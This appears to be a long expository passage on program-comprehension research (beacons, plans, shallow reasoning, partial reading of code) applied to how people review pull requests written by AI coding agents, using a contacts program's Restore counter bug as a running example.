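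Pham and Ghaleb compared agents' descriptions of code changes with people's. Agents did somewhat better at describing individual commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request. People did slightly better at summarising the whole pull request. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.88 and agents scored 0.86. A top-down reader takes their primary hypothesis from this summary, but the difference is very small. The score compares the summary with the commit messages, not with the code. An agent may have written both, so a summary can score well and still be wrong about the code.

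Agents also differ in how they lay out descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI Codex used headings and lists more than four other agents did. Projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, the highest rate of the five, and the median time from opening to merging or closing was 0.02 hours, a little over a minute. For Copilot, the figures were 43.0% and 13 hours. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers understand a change faster, but acknowledge that Codex's changes may simply have been easier or better. A minute is not long enough to understand most changes from scratch. The people who requested the changes must often have looked at the code before opening the pull request, or merged it without looking, and the headings did not speed up a careful review in either case.

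Gong and colleagues, Pham and Ghaleb, and Watanabe and colleagues all used the same public collection of pull requests, so their results are not independent. The agent pull requests in it date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have changed a great deal since. All three studies are observational, so they can link a kind of description to an outcome but can't show that one caused the other.

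Descriptions may also influence what reviewers look for. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) studied 80,000 GitHub pull requests, without focusing on those written by agents. Developers valued statements of purpose and explanations of the code, but stating the type of feedback wanted was the best predictor of acceptance and reviewer engagement. If reviewers respond to agents in the same way, an agent that asks them to check one part of a change might draw their attention away from the rest.

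Reviewers say they don't take an agent's account on trust. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. When asked what evidence would be enough to approve a change, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. A reviewer who does reason this way is forming their own hypotheses instead of borrowing the agent's. But survey respondents may report what they think they ought to do. The paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

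## Familiar cues in code: beacons, plans and conventions

Programmers usually recognise parts of a program from code they have seen before and use those parts to guess at the rest. This happens in both top-down and bottom-up reading, and it helps explain why experienced programmers read quickly. It can also lead a reviewer to accept code that only resembles something they know.

### Beacons

A beacon is a visible feature of code that signals what the code does. The standard example is a swap inside a loop. In this one, n is the length of the list:

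```
repeat n - 1 times:
    for i from 1 to n - 1:
        if list[i] > list[i + 1]:
            swap list[i] and list[i + 1]
```

Most programmers who notice the swap will think of sorting before they work out how the two loops fit together. Names can also be beacons. A reader who sees a routine called `sort` hardly needs the loops to tell what it does. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension* cites research by Dawn Lawrie and colleagues in which experienced programmers understood standard abbreviations, such as `cnt` for `count`, about as well as full words, but understood single letters significantly less well.

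A beacon makes a purpose likely but doesn't prove it. A swap suggests a sort, for example, but Tiemens points out that it might belong to an undo feature instead. Some beacons are so strong that readers notice them while looking for something else. Readers who notice a swap this way will later tend to expect a sort somewhere in the program.

Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers pay special attention to beacons by having experts and novices study a program briefly and then write down what they remembered. According to Tiemens, the experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while the novices recalled 13% and 30%. The difference between the novices' two figures was not statistically significant. The other lines included easy ones such as `begin` and `end`, and novices mostly remembered the top of the program, whereas many of the beacons were deep inside it. Experts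 who recognised a beacon sometimes remembered that the program sorted something, but not which method it used.

In the early experiments, researchers chose the beacons by intuition. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, instead used programmers' responses to identify informative lines. They used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half of the list. In their first experiment, 45 students and staff saw single lines in random order and rated how likely each was to come from a binary search. The line containing the name `binarysearch` scored highest. The line `mid := (high + low) div 2` scored higher than `m := (x + y) div 2`, although the calculation is the same. Advanced programmers rated the single-letter version lower than intermediate programmers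 did, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers.

In a second experiment, 30 programmers had to say which of three programs a line came from. The advanced group was not significantly more accurate than the intermediate group (66% against 63%), but it answered much faster. Crosby and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 19 people reading a whole binary search program. Experienced programmers concentrated on the informative parts, while novices hardly distinguished between parts.

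Readers who rely on beacons can misread code when a beacon is false, as when a swap appears in code that reverses a list. Wiedenbeck tested this in 1991, in work that the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review summarises. Novice and advanced programmers studied code with or without a false beacon, described what it did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. The false beacons tended to mislead them about the code's purpose. In related experiments she disguised real beacons, and found that programmers studied a program less deeply and simulated less of it in their heads when they had beacons. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did, so a false one may mislead them more.

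A name is an easy beacon to get wrong because nothing forces it to match the code. In an agent's pull request, the agent usually both names and writes the new routines, so it can call a routine `sort_contacts` even if it has misunderstood how the contacts should be sorted. Experienced readers may be fairly resistant to bad names, though. The same appendix describes a 1994 experiment by Teasley in which the style of variable names affected how well novices grasped a program's purpose but had no effect on experienced programmers. This is hard to reconcile with Lawrie's results, and names may not affect all reviewers equally.

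### Plans

A plan is a stereotyped piece of code that programmers recognise as the usual way to reach a goal. This one keeps a running total:

```
total = 0
for each order:
    total = total + order.amount
```

The line that adds to `total` could serve as a beacon for this plan. The plan includes everything an experienced reader expects to find with that line, such as a variable that starts at zero, a supply of new values, and an addition each time the loop repeats. Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* describes a plan as a template with slots that a reader fills with details from the program.

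Readers also fill slots with details they haven't seen yet. Détienne showed experienced programmers a program one instruction at a time and asked what they learned from each instruction and what they expected elsewhere in the program. When they saw an integer variable called `I`, they inferred that it was a counter and that there would be a loop. When they saw `I := 1`, they expected `I := I + 1` later. Their guesses were reasonable, but a reader who confidently expects a line may not check it closely when they reach it.

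The contacts program's change counter fits a plan of this kind. Counters usually start at zero and go up by one, and the counter line in Restore adds one as expected. Subtracting one, which Letovsky and Soloway considered correct, would look less familiar.

### Rules of discourse

Rules of discourse are conventions about how to write programs, much like the unwritten rules of conversation. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list several, including "no dead code", which means that a program shouldn't contain code that serves no purpose. Another is that a program should test for a condition only if the condition could be true. Programmers use such rules to draw conclusions that are not in the code itself. Consider this example:

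```
repeat 10 times:
    __________
    if number < 0:
        number = -number
    print square_root(number)
```

The blank line has to give `number` a value. It could read the value from the user or calculate it, for instance by adding 1 to the previous value. Both would run, but if the program only counted up from zero, `number` would never be negative and the test would be pointless. A reader who trusts the rule will therefore expect the line to read the number from the user.

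Soloway and Ehrlich (1982), in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, asked programmers to fill in a blank like this one. A second version set the number to zero before the loop, which suggested that the program would calculate the later values. Novices were significantly less likely to read the number from the user in this version, but more advanced programmers mostly still did. The advanced group was quicker than the novices when there was no conflict and slower when there was, which Soloway and Ehrlich took as a sign that only the advanced programmers had noticed the conflict.

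Readers can rely on these conclusions only as far as the writer followed the rules. If an agent checks for negative numbers where they can't occur, a reviewer may wrongly conclude that they can. None of these experiments used code written by agents, so they don't measure how often this happens.

### When code departs from the usual plan

Soloway and Ehrlich developed this work into the field's best-known test of plans, published in 1984 as *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*. They argued that expert programmers know both plans and the rules for combining them. They compared plan-like programs, which follow the usual forms, with unplan-like programs, which don't. Participants filled in one missing line of a program with whatever seemed best, without knowing what the program was for.

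According to Détienne's summary, experts did better than novices overall, and both groups did better on the plan-like versions. But the experts' scores dropped more than the novices' when the program was unplan-like. Because they knew the plans, experts tended to fill the blank with the line that would have been right in a plan-like program, an error novices had less reason to make.

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, report an earlier experiment of the same kind with exact figures. Their participants had taken at least two semesters of programming. One group saw a plan-like program for averaging a series of numbers, in which the user types 99999 to stop. In simplified notation it looked like this:

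```
sum = 0
__________
repeat:
    read number
    if number is not 99999:
        sum = sum + number
        count = count + 1
until number is 99999
average = sum / count
```

The missing line is `count = 0`, and 37 of 47 people got it right. The other group saw an unplan-like program that calculates the same average:

```
sum = -99999
__________
repeat:
    read number
    sum = sum + number
    count = count + 1
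until number is 99999
average = sum / count
```

This program adds the final 99999 to the sum and counts it like any other number. To compensate, the sum has to start at -99999 and the count at -1, so the missing line is `count = -1`. If the user types 10, 20 and 99999, the sum comes to 30 and the count to 2, and the average is correctly 15. If the count started at zero, it would reach 3 and the average would be 10.

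Only three of 44 people got this one right. They took about four minutes on average, while the 41 who got it wrong took less than two and a half. Three people are too few to conclude much about timing, but the difference in accuracy is very large. The researchers note that standard measures of complexity would rate the second program easier, because it is shorter and has less nesting.

It is unclear how widely programmers share the same plans. The appendix to the systematic review describes a 1987 experiment by Vessey, who found that programmers' knowledge varied a great deal and did not seem to consist of standard scripts. It also describes a 1990 experiment by Davies, who found that programmers trained in program design used cues from plans when looking for bugs. Davies concluded that plans are not necessarily a mark of expertise in general. Pennington's professionals seemed to remember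 short programs by the order of the steps rather than by purpose. Unusual code has a clear effect, but reviewers may differ in what they find unusual.

### Shallow and deep reasoning

Von Mayrhauser and Vans distinguish two ways to match a plan to code. In shallow reasoning, a reader recognises the plan and accepts the match without detailed analysis. In deep reasoning, the reader works out how the parts of the code affect one another. Many experts reason shallowly when they meet a familiar plan.

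Suppose an agent is asked to sort a list and writes only the inner loop of the earlier example:

```
for i from 1 to n - 1:
    if list[i] > list[i + 1]:
        swap list[i] and list[i + 1]
```

The code still swaps values inside a loop, so a reader reasoning shallowly could easily label it "sort" and move on. Someone reasoning more deeply might try it on the list 3, 2, 1. The loop swaps 3 and 2 to give 2, 3, 1, then swaps 3 and 1 to give 2, 1, 3, and stops with the list still out of order. It moves the largest value to the end but doesn't sort the rest. A test might not reveal the mistake either, because some lists, such as 1, 3, 2, come out in order.

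Even so, shallow reasoning is usually sensible. Most code that looks like a sort is one, and tracing every familiar loop would take a long time, find very little, and use up memory and attention that the reader needs for less familiar code. The experienced readers whom Crosby and colleagues tracked were selective in much the same way. But a reader has to decide which code deserves a closer look before taking one, and familiar code gives them little reason to look closer.

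### Does this make agent code risky to review?

These findings suggest an argument about agent code:

1. Agents write code in common idioms, the forms that most programmers know.
2. Common idioms encourage reviewers to reason shallowly.
3. Shallow reasoning misses errors that leave the appearance of the idiom intact.

If all this is true, reviewers will tend to approve agent code that looks conventional but has a mistake in the details.

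*When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how conventional agents' code looks. The study examined merged pull requests by three agents, Copilot, Cursor and Devin, in popular Python projects. It used a tool called pycefr to sort the language constructs in the new code into six levels, modelled on the European scale for learners of foreign languages. An `if` statement is at the lowest level, A1. A list comprehension, which builds a list in a single expression, is at B2. Metaclasses, an advanced feature that few programmers need, are at C2.

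Just over 90% of the constructs in the agents' code were at the two basic levels, and only 0.38% were at C2. People's code was very similar. In 39 projects that had both kinds of code, basic constructs made up more than 88% of each. Agents used slightly more C1 constructs, and people used slightly more C2 constructs. Exceptions included 79 agent pull requests with unusually many advanced constructs. Most of these pull requests added features or fixed bugs.

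This supports the claim that agent code uses familiar elements, but it doesn't show that agents use common idioms. An idiom or plan is a way of combining constructs, which are single elements of the language. The two averaging programs use almost the same basic constructs, yet most people completed one correctly and hardly anyone did so for the other. A tool that counts constructs would barely distinguish them. The study also left out Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, because their commits appear under the names of human developers. It covered only merged pull requests, so its figures exclude any strange-looking code that reviewers rejected.

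The similarity to human code also weakens the argument as a warning about agents in particular, because if familiar constructs encourage shallow reasoning, they do so in human code too. Agent code would be riskier only if it contained more of the errors that familiar constructs hide, or if reviewers lost some other warning sign. For example, a human author who doesn't understand a problem might write awkward code that makes a reviewer suspicious, while an agent might make the same mistake in tidy code. This is speculation, and counting constructs can't show whether it is true.

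The evidence that familiar forms encourage shallow reasoning is reasonably good. Wiedenbeck's participants studied code less deeply when it had beacons. But they were trying to understand a program, and a reviewer who expects to find mistakes may read more suspiciously.

The classic experiments tested something slightly different from whether reviewers miss errors in code that looks correct. The unplan-like averaging program was correct but looked wrong. The false-beacon experiments come closer, because the beacons made code look like something it wasn't, but they misled people about a program's purpose rather than whether it worked.

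### An experiment with wrong assertions

In July, Kaufman and Murali (2026) published a more direct test with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true and raises an error if it isn't. Each assertion in the experiment was meant to check the result of a short function.

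Participants saw a function, a description of what it should do and an assertion, sometimes with a comment explaining the assertion. They had to assume the function was right and judge whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. Each participant judged up to ten assertions, drawn from a set covering 26 functions.

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but tended to accept assertions. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

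The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, in order and without repeats. This is the wrong assertion, with clearer names:

```
assert result == sorted([value for value in first
                         if value in second
                         and result.count(value) == 1])
```

The part in square brackets goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. The assertion then sorts these values and checks that they match the result. Everything the description calls for seems to be there, including what looks like a check for repeats.

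Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion goes through the first list and keeps each number that is in the second list and occurs once in the result. It keeps both 1s and drops the 2, then compares [1, 1] with the correct answer, [1], and raises an error. The condition checks for repeats in the result, which never has any, so it doesn't remove repeats from the first list.

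Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognised that it was right. The phrase `count(value) == 1` is a natural way to require that a value be unique, so it may have worked as a false beacon.

Kaufman and Murali give another example, in which an assertion uses the condition `i != j` when checking whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Programmers usually use `i` and `j` for positions in a list, and this condition is the normal way to avoid comparing an item with itself. But here `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, so the assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, even though the difference between them is zero.

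The timings are also consistent with shallow reasoning. Participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took nearly the same time.

To find out how people made these judgements, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud about five of the functions. Participants often compared the parts of the assertion with the parts of the function or its description. This worked well when the assertion had an obvious gap. One function checks whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. Its wrong assertion left out the integer requirement, and 75% of participants in the main experiment caught the error. But comparing parts doesn't help much if every part appears to be present, as in `common`.

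In 18 of the 29 cases where participants thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and were confirming it. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

Some of the experiment's results don't fit the argument. One function had the opposite pattern, with 82% of participants recognising the wrong assertion as wrong but only 18% recognising the correct one as correct. People therefore don't accept everything they see, and they can reject good code when something about it looks wrong. The figures for single functions are rough, because on average only about 14 people judged each version. Experience also didn't predict accuracy, although Soloway and Ehrlich's results might suggest that a familiar form would mislead experts most easily.

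The comments made no overall difference to accuracy, although Kaufman and Murali had expected them to help. Participants did not do significantly better with accurate comments than with no comment. They did significantly worse with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with accurate ones, yet they felt more confident with these incomplete comments than with none (4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99). An agent's incomplete description of its changes could likewise make a reviewer feel that they understand the code better than they do.

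The experiment differs considerably from reviewing an agent's pull request. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much older than the models in today's agents. Kaufman and Murali argue that this matters little because they were studying people's understanding, but newer models may make different mistakes. Each assertion concerned one short function, and participants didn't have to navigate a project or decide whether to merge anything. About half of the assertions were wrong, probably a much higher rate than most reviewers face. The researchers had also planned to study comments, and analysed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions after noticing it. Since the experiment included no assertions written by people, it can't show that AI authorship made the errors harder to see.

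It is still good evidence that programmers often miss errors in plausible code and don't feel any less sure when they do.

### The advantages of conventional code

Agents still have good reason to write conventional code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans conclude from Soloway's work that unconventional code is much harder to understand, even for experts. If an agent had written the unplan-like averaging program, most reviewers would probably have struggled with it, and some might have introduced a bug by "correcting" the count to start at zero.

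Conventional code can also make some mistakes easier to see. A reader who knows what normally belongs in a plan is more likely to notice when part of it is missing, as most participants did with the missing integer requirement. If a running total doesn't start at zero, or a program tests for something that can't happen, an experienced reader has a reason to stop. In unconventional code, they might take the same oddity for part of the design.

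So a conventional style probably helps reviewers understand most code correctly and spot departures from the usual form, but it does little to help them catch a mistake that fits the form, such as the one in Restore's counter line.

A reviewer can catch such mistakes by trying a concrete case before deciding whether the code looks right. The list 1, 1, 2 exposes the wrong assertion for `common`, and 3, 2, 1 exposes the incomplete sort. Kaufman and Murali didn't test whether this habit improves accuracy, and they saw no clear link between the number of strategies people used and whether they were right. The habit can also miss mistakes. Someone who has read only the diff won't discover the counter mistake by trying out Restore on a contact.

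## Reading only part of a program

The check that explains Restore's counter line is in code the agent didn't change, so a reviewer will see it only if they read beyond the diff. Maintainers also have to decide how much of a program to read, and researchers distinguish two strategies. In systematic reading, a programmer traces how the whole program works before changing it. In as-needed reading, they study only the parts that seem relevant to the task. Programmers can use either strategy top-down or bottom-up, because the strategies differ in how much people read, not where they start.

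### Does systematic reading work better?

In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Littman, Pinto and colleagues (1987) identified the two strategies by videotaping experienced programmers as they extended a personnel records program. Systematic readers traced data through the program to learn how it behaved as a whole, while others concentrated on the parts they expected to change. The systematic readers modified the program more successfully. Corritore and Wiedenbeck report in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* that this was attributed to their being better at detecting interactions between the code they were changing and code elsewhere.

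The *Extended Online Appendix* describes the difference in terms of static knowledge, which covers a program's objects, actions and working parts, and causal knowledge, which covers how those parts affect one another. Systematic readers gained both kinds, and as-needed readers gained only static knowledge. In the contacts program, a reviewer can learn from the diff that Delete adds one to a counter, which is static knowledge. The reviewer can't learn from the diff that a counter above zero makes the program save its data when the session ends, which is causal knowledge.

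The programmers chose their own strategies, so perhaps the better programmers preferred to read systematically. The program was also short. *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, by Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, puts it at only 200 lines. The three researchers wanted to know whether systematic reading would still help with a larger program, so they gave 38 computer science students a 3,600-line program for running a library. The students had to remove every trace of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and then add borrowers' email addresses.

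Karahasanović and colleagues counted a student as a systematic reader if the student tried to get an overview of the program before changing it, by reading its documentation or code or by running it. Under this definition, which is less strict than requiring students to trace the whole program, 22 students were systematic and 16 read as needed.

| | Systematic | As-needed |
|---|---|---|
| First task correct | 82% | 62% |
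| Second task correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both tasks correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time, first task | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Median time, second task | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Median time, both tasks | 112 minutes | 107 minutes |

The systematic students were slower at first but made up most of the lost time in the second task. If review works the same way, getting an overview is more worthwhile for someone who reviews a project every week than for someone who reviews only one pull request. The groups were small, though, and these students also chose their own strategies.

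For *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy chose a 65,000-line text editor because nobody could trace a program that long in an afternoon. They gave five developers an hour to investigate the code and two hours to change it so that users could switch off automatic saving. Two developers needed little more than one of the two hours to produce very good solutions. Two others failed, and the fifth wrote a working but poor-quality solution.

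The best two participants read only part of the program. They searched for particular names, followed references from one routine to another, and wrote a plan that named the routines they would change. The two who failed scrolled and guessed more. One of them paused at the most important routine, with the word "Autosave" on the screen, but showed no sign of noticing it. Robillard and colleagues suggest that people discover relevant code only if they are looking for it.

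These findings are only suggestive, because the study had five participants, all students or recent graduates, and the two who failed were also the least experienced. But they suggest that the choice between reading everything and reading a little is too simple, since the successful developers read a small part of the program and had a reason for opening each piece.

### Scattered plans

A scattered plan is one whose lines are far apart in a program. In the running total from the previous section, by contrast, the starting value, loop and addition are next to each other, so a reader can take them in together. Letovsky and Soloway argued that readers are less likely to recognise a plan the further apart its lines are.

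Letovsky and Soloway found that programmers who meet one line of a scattered plan prefer to guess from the surrounding code, names and documentation rather than suspend judgement until they find the rest or go looking for it. The guess is often right, but when it is wrong, the mistake can carry over into whatever they write next, as it did for the maintainer who copied the counter line.

That line belongs to what Letovsky and Soloway call a dirty-bit plan, in which a program keeps track of whether its data have changed since it last saved them. In the contacts program, one part of the plan is in Delete and the other is at the end of the session. Restoring a contact undoes a deletion, so Restore should subtract one:

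```
restore(record):
    record.deleted = false
    change_counter = change_counter - 1
```

The only harm in the agent's version is an unnecessary save.

However, subtracting one is right only if every restore cancels a deletion that is already in the count, which the diff doesn't show either. This was true in the 1986 task because users could restore a record only during the session in which they had deleted it. Suppose the contacts program also lets users restore people they deleted in earlier sessions. A new session starts with the counter at zero. The user restores an old contact, which takes the counter to minus one, and then adds a new contact, which brings it back to zero. The program therefore saves nothing and loses both changes. With the agent's plus sign, the counter would have reached two and the program would have saved them.

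So a reviewer who finds the end-of-session check also needs to know which contacts a user can restore before telling the agent to change the sign. Otherwise, the change could cause data loss instead of just an unnecessary save. The line depends on both facts about the rest of the program, and a reader who has found the first may feel that they have finished.

Letovsky and Soloway thought that better documentation would have prevented the original mistake. They would have stated the counter's goal alongside its role. For plans in general, they proposed an entry that names the goal and lists every place involved. For the contacts program, it might look like this:

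```
Goal: save the contacts only if they have changed
How:  commands that change contacts adjust change_counter
      the end-of-session routine saves if it is not 0
Used in: create, delete, restore, end of session
```

They had not yet tested whether such entries help, and they expected a fully satisfactory method to need automated tools. A coding agent could now write an entry like this in every pull request description. The reviewer would still have to check the entry, because an agent that has missed one of the places will also leave that place off the list.

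### Code that nobody needed

Letovsky and Soloway's participants also overlooked code that had no effect. The personnel program could hold only a fixed number of records, and it enforced the limit twice. A version for the contacts program, with a limit of 1,000, might look like this:

```
create(contact):
    if number_of_contacts = 1000:
        show "Database full" and stop
    ...

load_file():
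    for each contact in the file:
        if 1000 contacts are already loaded:
            show "Database full" and stop
        ...
```

Users can't create a 1,001st contact, so the file will never contain one and the second check will never find anything. Neither the author of the original program nor any of its readers noticed this, so none of them decided whether to keep the second check. A cautious programmer might keep it in case some other program adds to the file.

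The other case was in the routine that looked up records. To save time, the program stored the position of the last record it had found. If the user asked for the same record again, the program copied the stored position into the variable for the current position, which already held that value. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail realised that the copying did nothing, and removing it would have eliminated three lines and two variables.

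These redundancies didn't cause errors. Letovsky and Soloway admit that the unnecessary copying could make the code's meaning clearer. But they don't think the readers noticed the copying and approved of it, because programmers who noticed similar redundancies were often very upset and recommended rewriting the code.

Readers tend to assume that every piece of code does something essential, and someone who reads only part of a program is unlikely to notice when one doesn't. Letovsky and Soloway concluded that maintainers add new code but seldom remove old code, so programs become larger and harder to understand.

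People can also make the opposite mistake. LaToza gives the example of a developer who thought a call to another routine was redundant, but the program could reach that point in several situations the developer hadn't considered. To tell whether code is redundant, and so whether to keep or delete it, a reader has to know about code elsewhere.

### What a diff hides

A diff draws the reader's attention to local text even more strongly than a program listing does. Letovsky and Soloway's participants had all 300 lines of the program and documentation that some called better than average, but they still judged lines by what was nearby. A reviewer has to leave the diff to judge a line by anything else. None of the experiments in this section tested people reviewing diffs, so what follows is an inference from how programmers read whole programs.

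Letovsky and Soloway believed that programmers are most likely to leave an assumption unchecked when it seems plausible, it doesn't seem important, and checking it looks like a lot of work. Restore's counter line fits this description well because it matches the line in Delete, it looks like routine bookkeeping, and the code that would explain it is somewhere else.

Searching for the counter's name would make checking much easier. Most programming tools can list every place where a program uses a variable, and here the list would include the end-of-session check. Letovsky and Soloway distinguished the effort of starting a tool from the effort of finding the answer in its output. If a reviewer has the project open in an editor, both are small for a variable used in four places. A reviewer reading the diff in a web browser may have to open the project first, and a variable used in 400 places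 would produce a long list.

A tool can also lead an as-needed reader to distant code without a search. One student in Karahasanović and colleagues' experiment deleted the field that held the ISBN and used the resulting error messages to find most of the code that depended on it. The student then went through the program's dialogue windows to find the rest. This works when a mistake breaks something the tool can detect. Code that adds one where it should subtract one is still valid, so it produces no error message.

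Duplicated code is harder to find, because the reviewer may have no name to search for. Suppose an agent needs to compare phone numbers and writes a routine that removes their spaces and brackets, but the project already has one under another name in another file. The diff shows only the new routine, which looks sensible. A reviewer who knows the project well may remember the old one, but anyone else would have to suspect that it existed before they could look for it. If a maintainer later corrects only one of the routines, the program will treat the same phone number in two different ways.

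Reviewers missing duplicated code is a realistic worry with agents. Research on GitHub pull requests from January 2026 found that agents often miss chances to reuse existing code, but it doesn't show how often reviewers notice. Letovsky and Soloway's participants missed redundancy in a 300-line program, and reviewers seem unlikely to do better in a large project when one of the two copies is outside the diff.

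Research by Pham and Ghaleb from the same month also found that agent pull requests typically changed slightly fewer files than human ones. The number of files in a diff is a poor guide to how many other files the change depends on, so agent changes are not necessarily easier to review. The Restore change, for example, adds one routine to one file, but its correctness depends on code outside the diff.

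A compact change can be a sign that the developer investigated too little of the program. In Robillard and colleagues' experiment, the three less successful developers put nearly all of their new code in one routine, although the editor's design called for changes in several places. Robillard and colleagues attributed this to inadequate investigation, since people put code in the place they understand best. Those changes would have been short and convenient to review. It is unknown whether agents' changes are compact for the same reason, and a change may involve few files just because the task was small.

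### Is it enough to read what seems relevant?

The main argument for as-needed reading is that there is no practical alternative. Koenemann and Robertson argued that systematic reading takes too much effort as programs grow, and none of their programmers tried it, even with a program of 636 lines. On average, they looked at a fifth of its procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of its lines. Nobody looked at more than about half of the code. The programmers never saw a quarter of the procedures and functions, even as names on a chart.

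The programmers treated code differently according to how relevant they thought it was. They read the code they had to change or wanted to copy. They also read code that might interact with it, but only when they noticed the interaction and thought they needed to understand it. They used the rest mainly to find their way around. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a programmer can't judge the importance of an interaction they haven't noticed.

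The programmers generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson thought the programmers would have noticed most of these as soon as they tested their changes, which the experiment didn't allow.

Reading only part of a program is easier to defend when tests exercise the interaction in question, because a failing test will reveal a conflict that the reviewer would otherwise have to find. This doesn't help with Restore, because a simple test of the command would pass with either sign. A test for the lost-data problem would need to restore a contact from an earlier session, make another change and then reopen the program. Someone would probably write that test only if they already understood the counter. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, a reviewer has even less reason to assume that the tests cover interactions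 the agent overlooked.

The experiment may also have made as-needed reading look more natural than it is. The programmers could see only one piece of code or documentation at a time, and they said switching was a burden. They were also told to work efficiently. But all of them said they had worked as they normally did, and one chose to start with an overview, assuming that "my employer wants me to do it right and not fast".

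Von Mayrhauser and Vans make a more general case for partial reading. They observe that most theories of comprehension assume the programmer wants to understand all of the code, even though some tasks require only partial understanding. For such tasks, trying to understand all of the code wastes time.

### Reading according to the goal

The right amount of reading may depend on the job. In *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one software engineer for two years from the day he joined a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks, usually asked him to draw a map of the system as he understood it, and watched him work for half an hour.

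The engineer used both strategies. When he fixed bugs or did routine maintenance, he read only the code he needed to solve the problem, and ran simulations. When he added a feature, he believed he had to understand how the system worked overall, so that the new feature wouldn't interfere with existing ones. He spent much more time reading, and also consulted documentation and other people. Singer and Lethbridge concluded that a programmer's goal determines the strategy, and that each strategy suits different goals.

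The evidence comes from only one person, but the reasoning applies well to review. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, the reviewer can safely read just that line. Restore is a new feature, and its main risk is that it won't fit with what the program already does. By Singer and Lethbridge's account, its author should want broad knowledge of the program, and a reviewer responsible for whether it fits needs that knowledge too. Both diffs are only a few lines long, so a reviewer who decides how much to read based on the length of the diff will give both changes the same attention.

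The argument fails when a change is mislabeled. An agent's pull request may be titled "Fix search" but also alter how the program stores contacts. The reviewer has to read enough to find out what kind of change it is before deciding how much more to read.

Reading parts of a program might also lead to a broad understanding of it over time. Corritore and Wiedenbeck asked 30 professional programmers to study a program of about 800 lines and later make two changes to it. The programmers opened 75% of the available files during the study period, 46% during the first change and 39% during the second. The researchers still concluded that the programmers built up a broad view of the program over the two sessions, which were seven to ten days apart. But they recorded only which files the programmers opened, which is weak evidence of what the programmers understood.

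Singer and Lethbridge's engineer formed a partial picture of the program while fixing a problem, but it tended to fade once he moved on to other problems. A regular reviewer of a project may therefore gain less from earlier reviews than the number of files they have seen suggests. An agent may also have changed those files since the reviewer saw them.

### More understanding doesn't always mean better work

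Shaft and Vessey (2006), in *The Role of Cognitive Fit in the Relationship Between Software Comprehension*, found that whether better comprehension leads to better changes depends on what the programmer is trying to do. Reading less of a program may therefore not always lead to worse changes. They tested 24 professionals who maintained accounting software. Each worked on two programs of just over 400 lines. One handled payroll, which was familiar to them, and the other analysed water quality, which was not.

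The participants studied each program for 15 minutes, answered 20 questions about it without looking at the code, and spent 35 minutes on a change. They then answered another 20 questions so that Shaft and Vessey could measure how much their comprehension had improved while they worked. Half of the participants had to make the programs produce new information from an additional file, which depended mostly on knowing what the program was for. The other half had to add another level of subtotals to a report, which depended mostly on knowing the order in which the program did things.

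Shaft and Vessey expected people to think about a familiar program mainly in terms of its purpose, and about an unfamiliar one mainly in terms of its steps. When this way of thinking suited the change, participants whose comprehension improved more tended to do better on the change (correlations of 0.49 and 0.52). When it didn't suit the change, those whose comprehension improved more tended to do worse (-0.30 and -0.35). Each correlation is rough because it comes from only 12 people, but the overall difference between suitable and unsuitable conditions was statistically significant.

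Shaft and Vessey argue that understanding a program and changing it compete for attention. Someone whose picture of the program doesn't suit the change tends to keep learning the same kind of thing, which doesn't help with the change. They also found that how well participants understood the program, at the start or the end, didn't predict how well they changed it.

This is good evidence against telling programmers to understand as much as possible, but weaker evidence that reviewers can safely understand less. The scores mostly measured how much of the change people completed in 35 minutes, and there were few errors to count. A participant who spent ten minutes learning something irrelevant had ten minutes less for programming. Reviewers may also have to choose what to read when time is short, but they have no code to finish, and understanding the change is a large part of their job.

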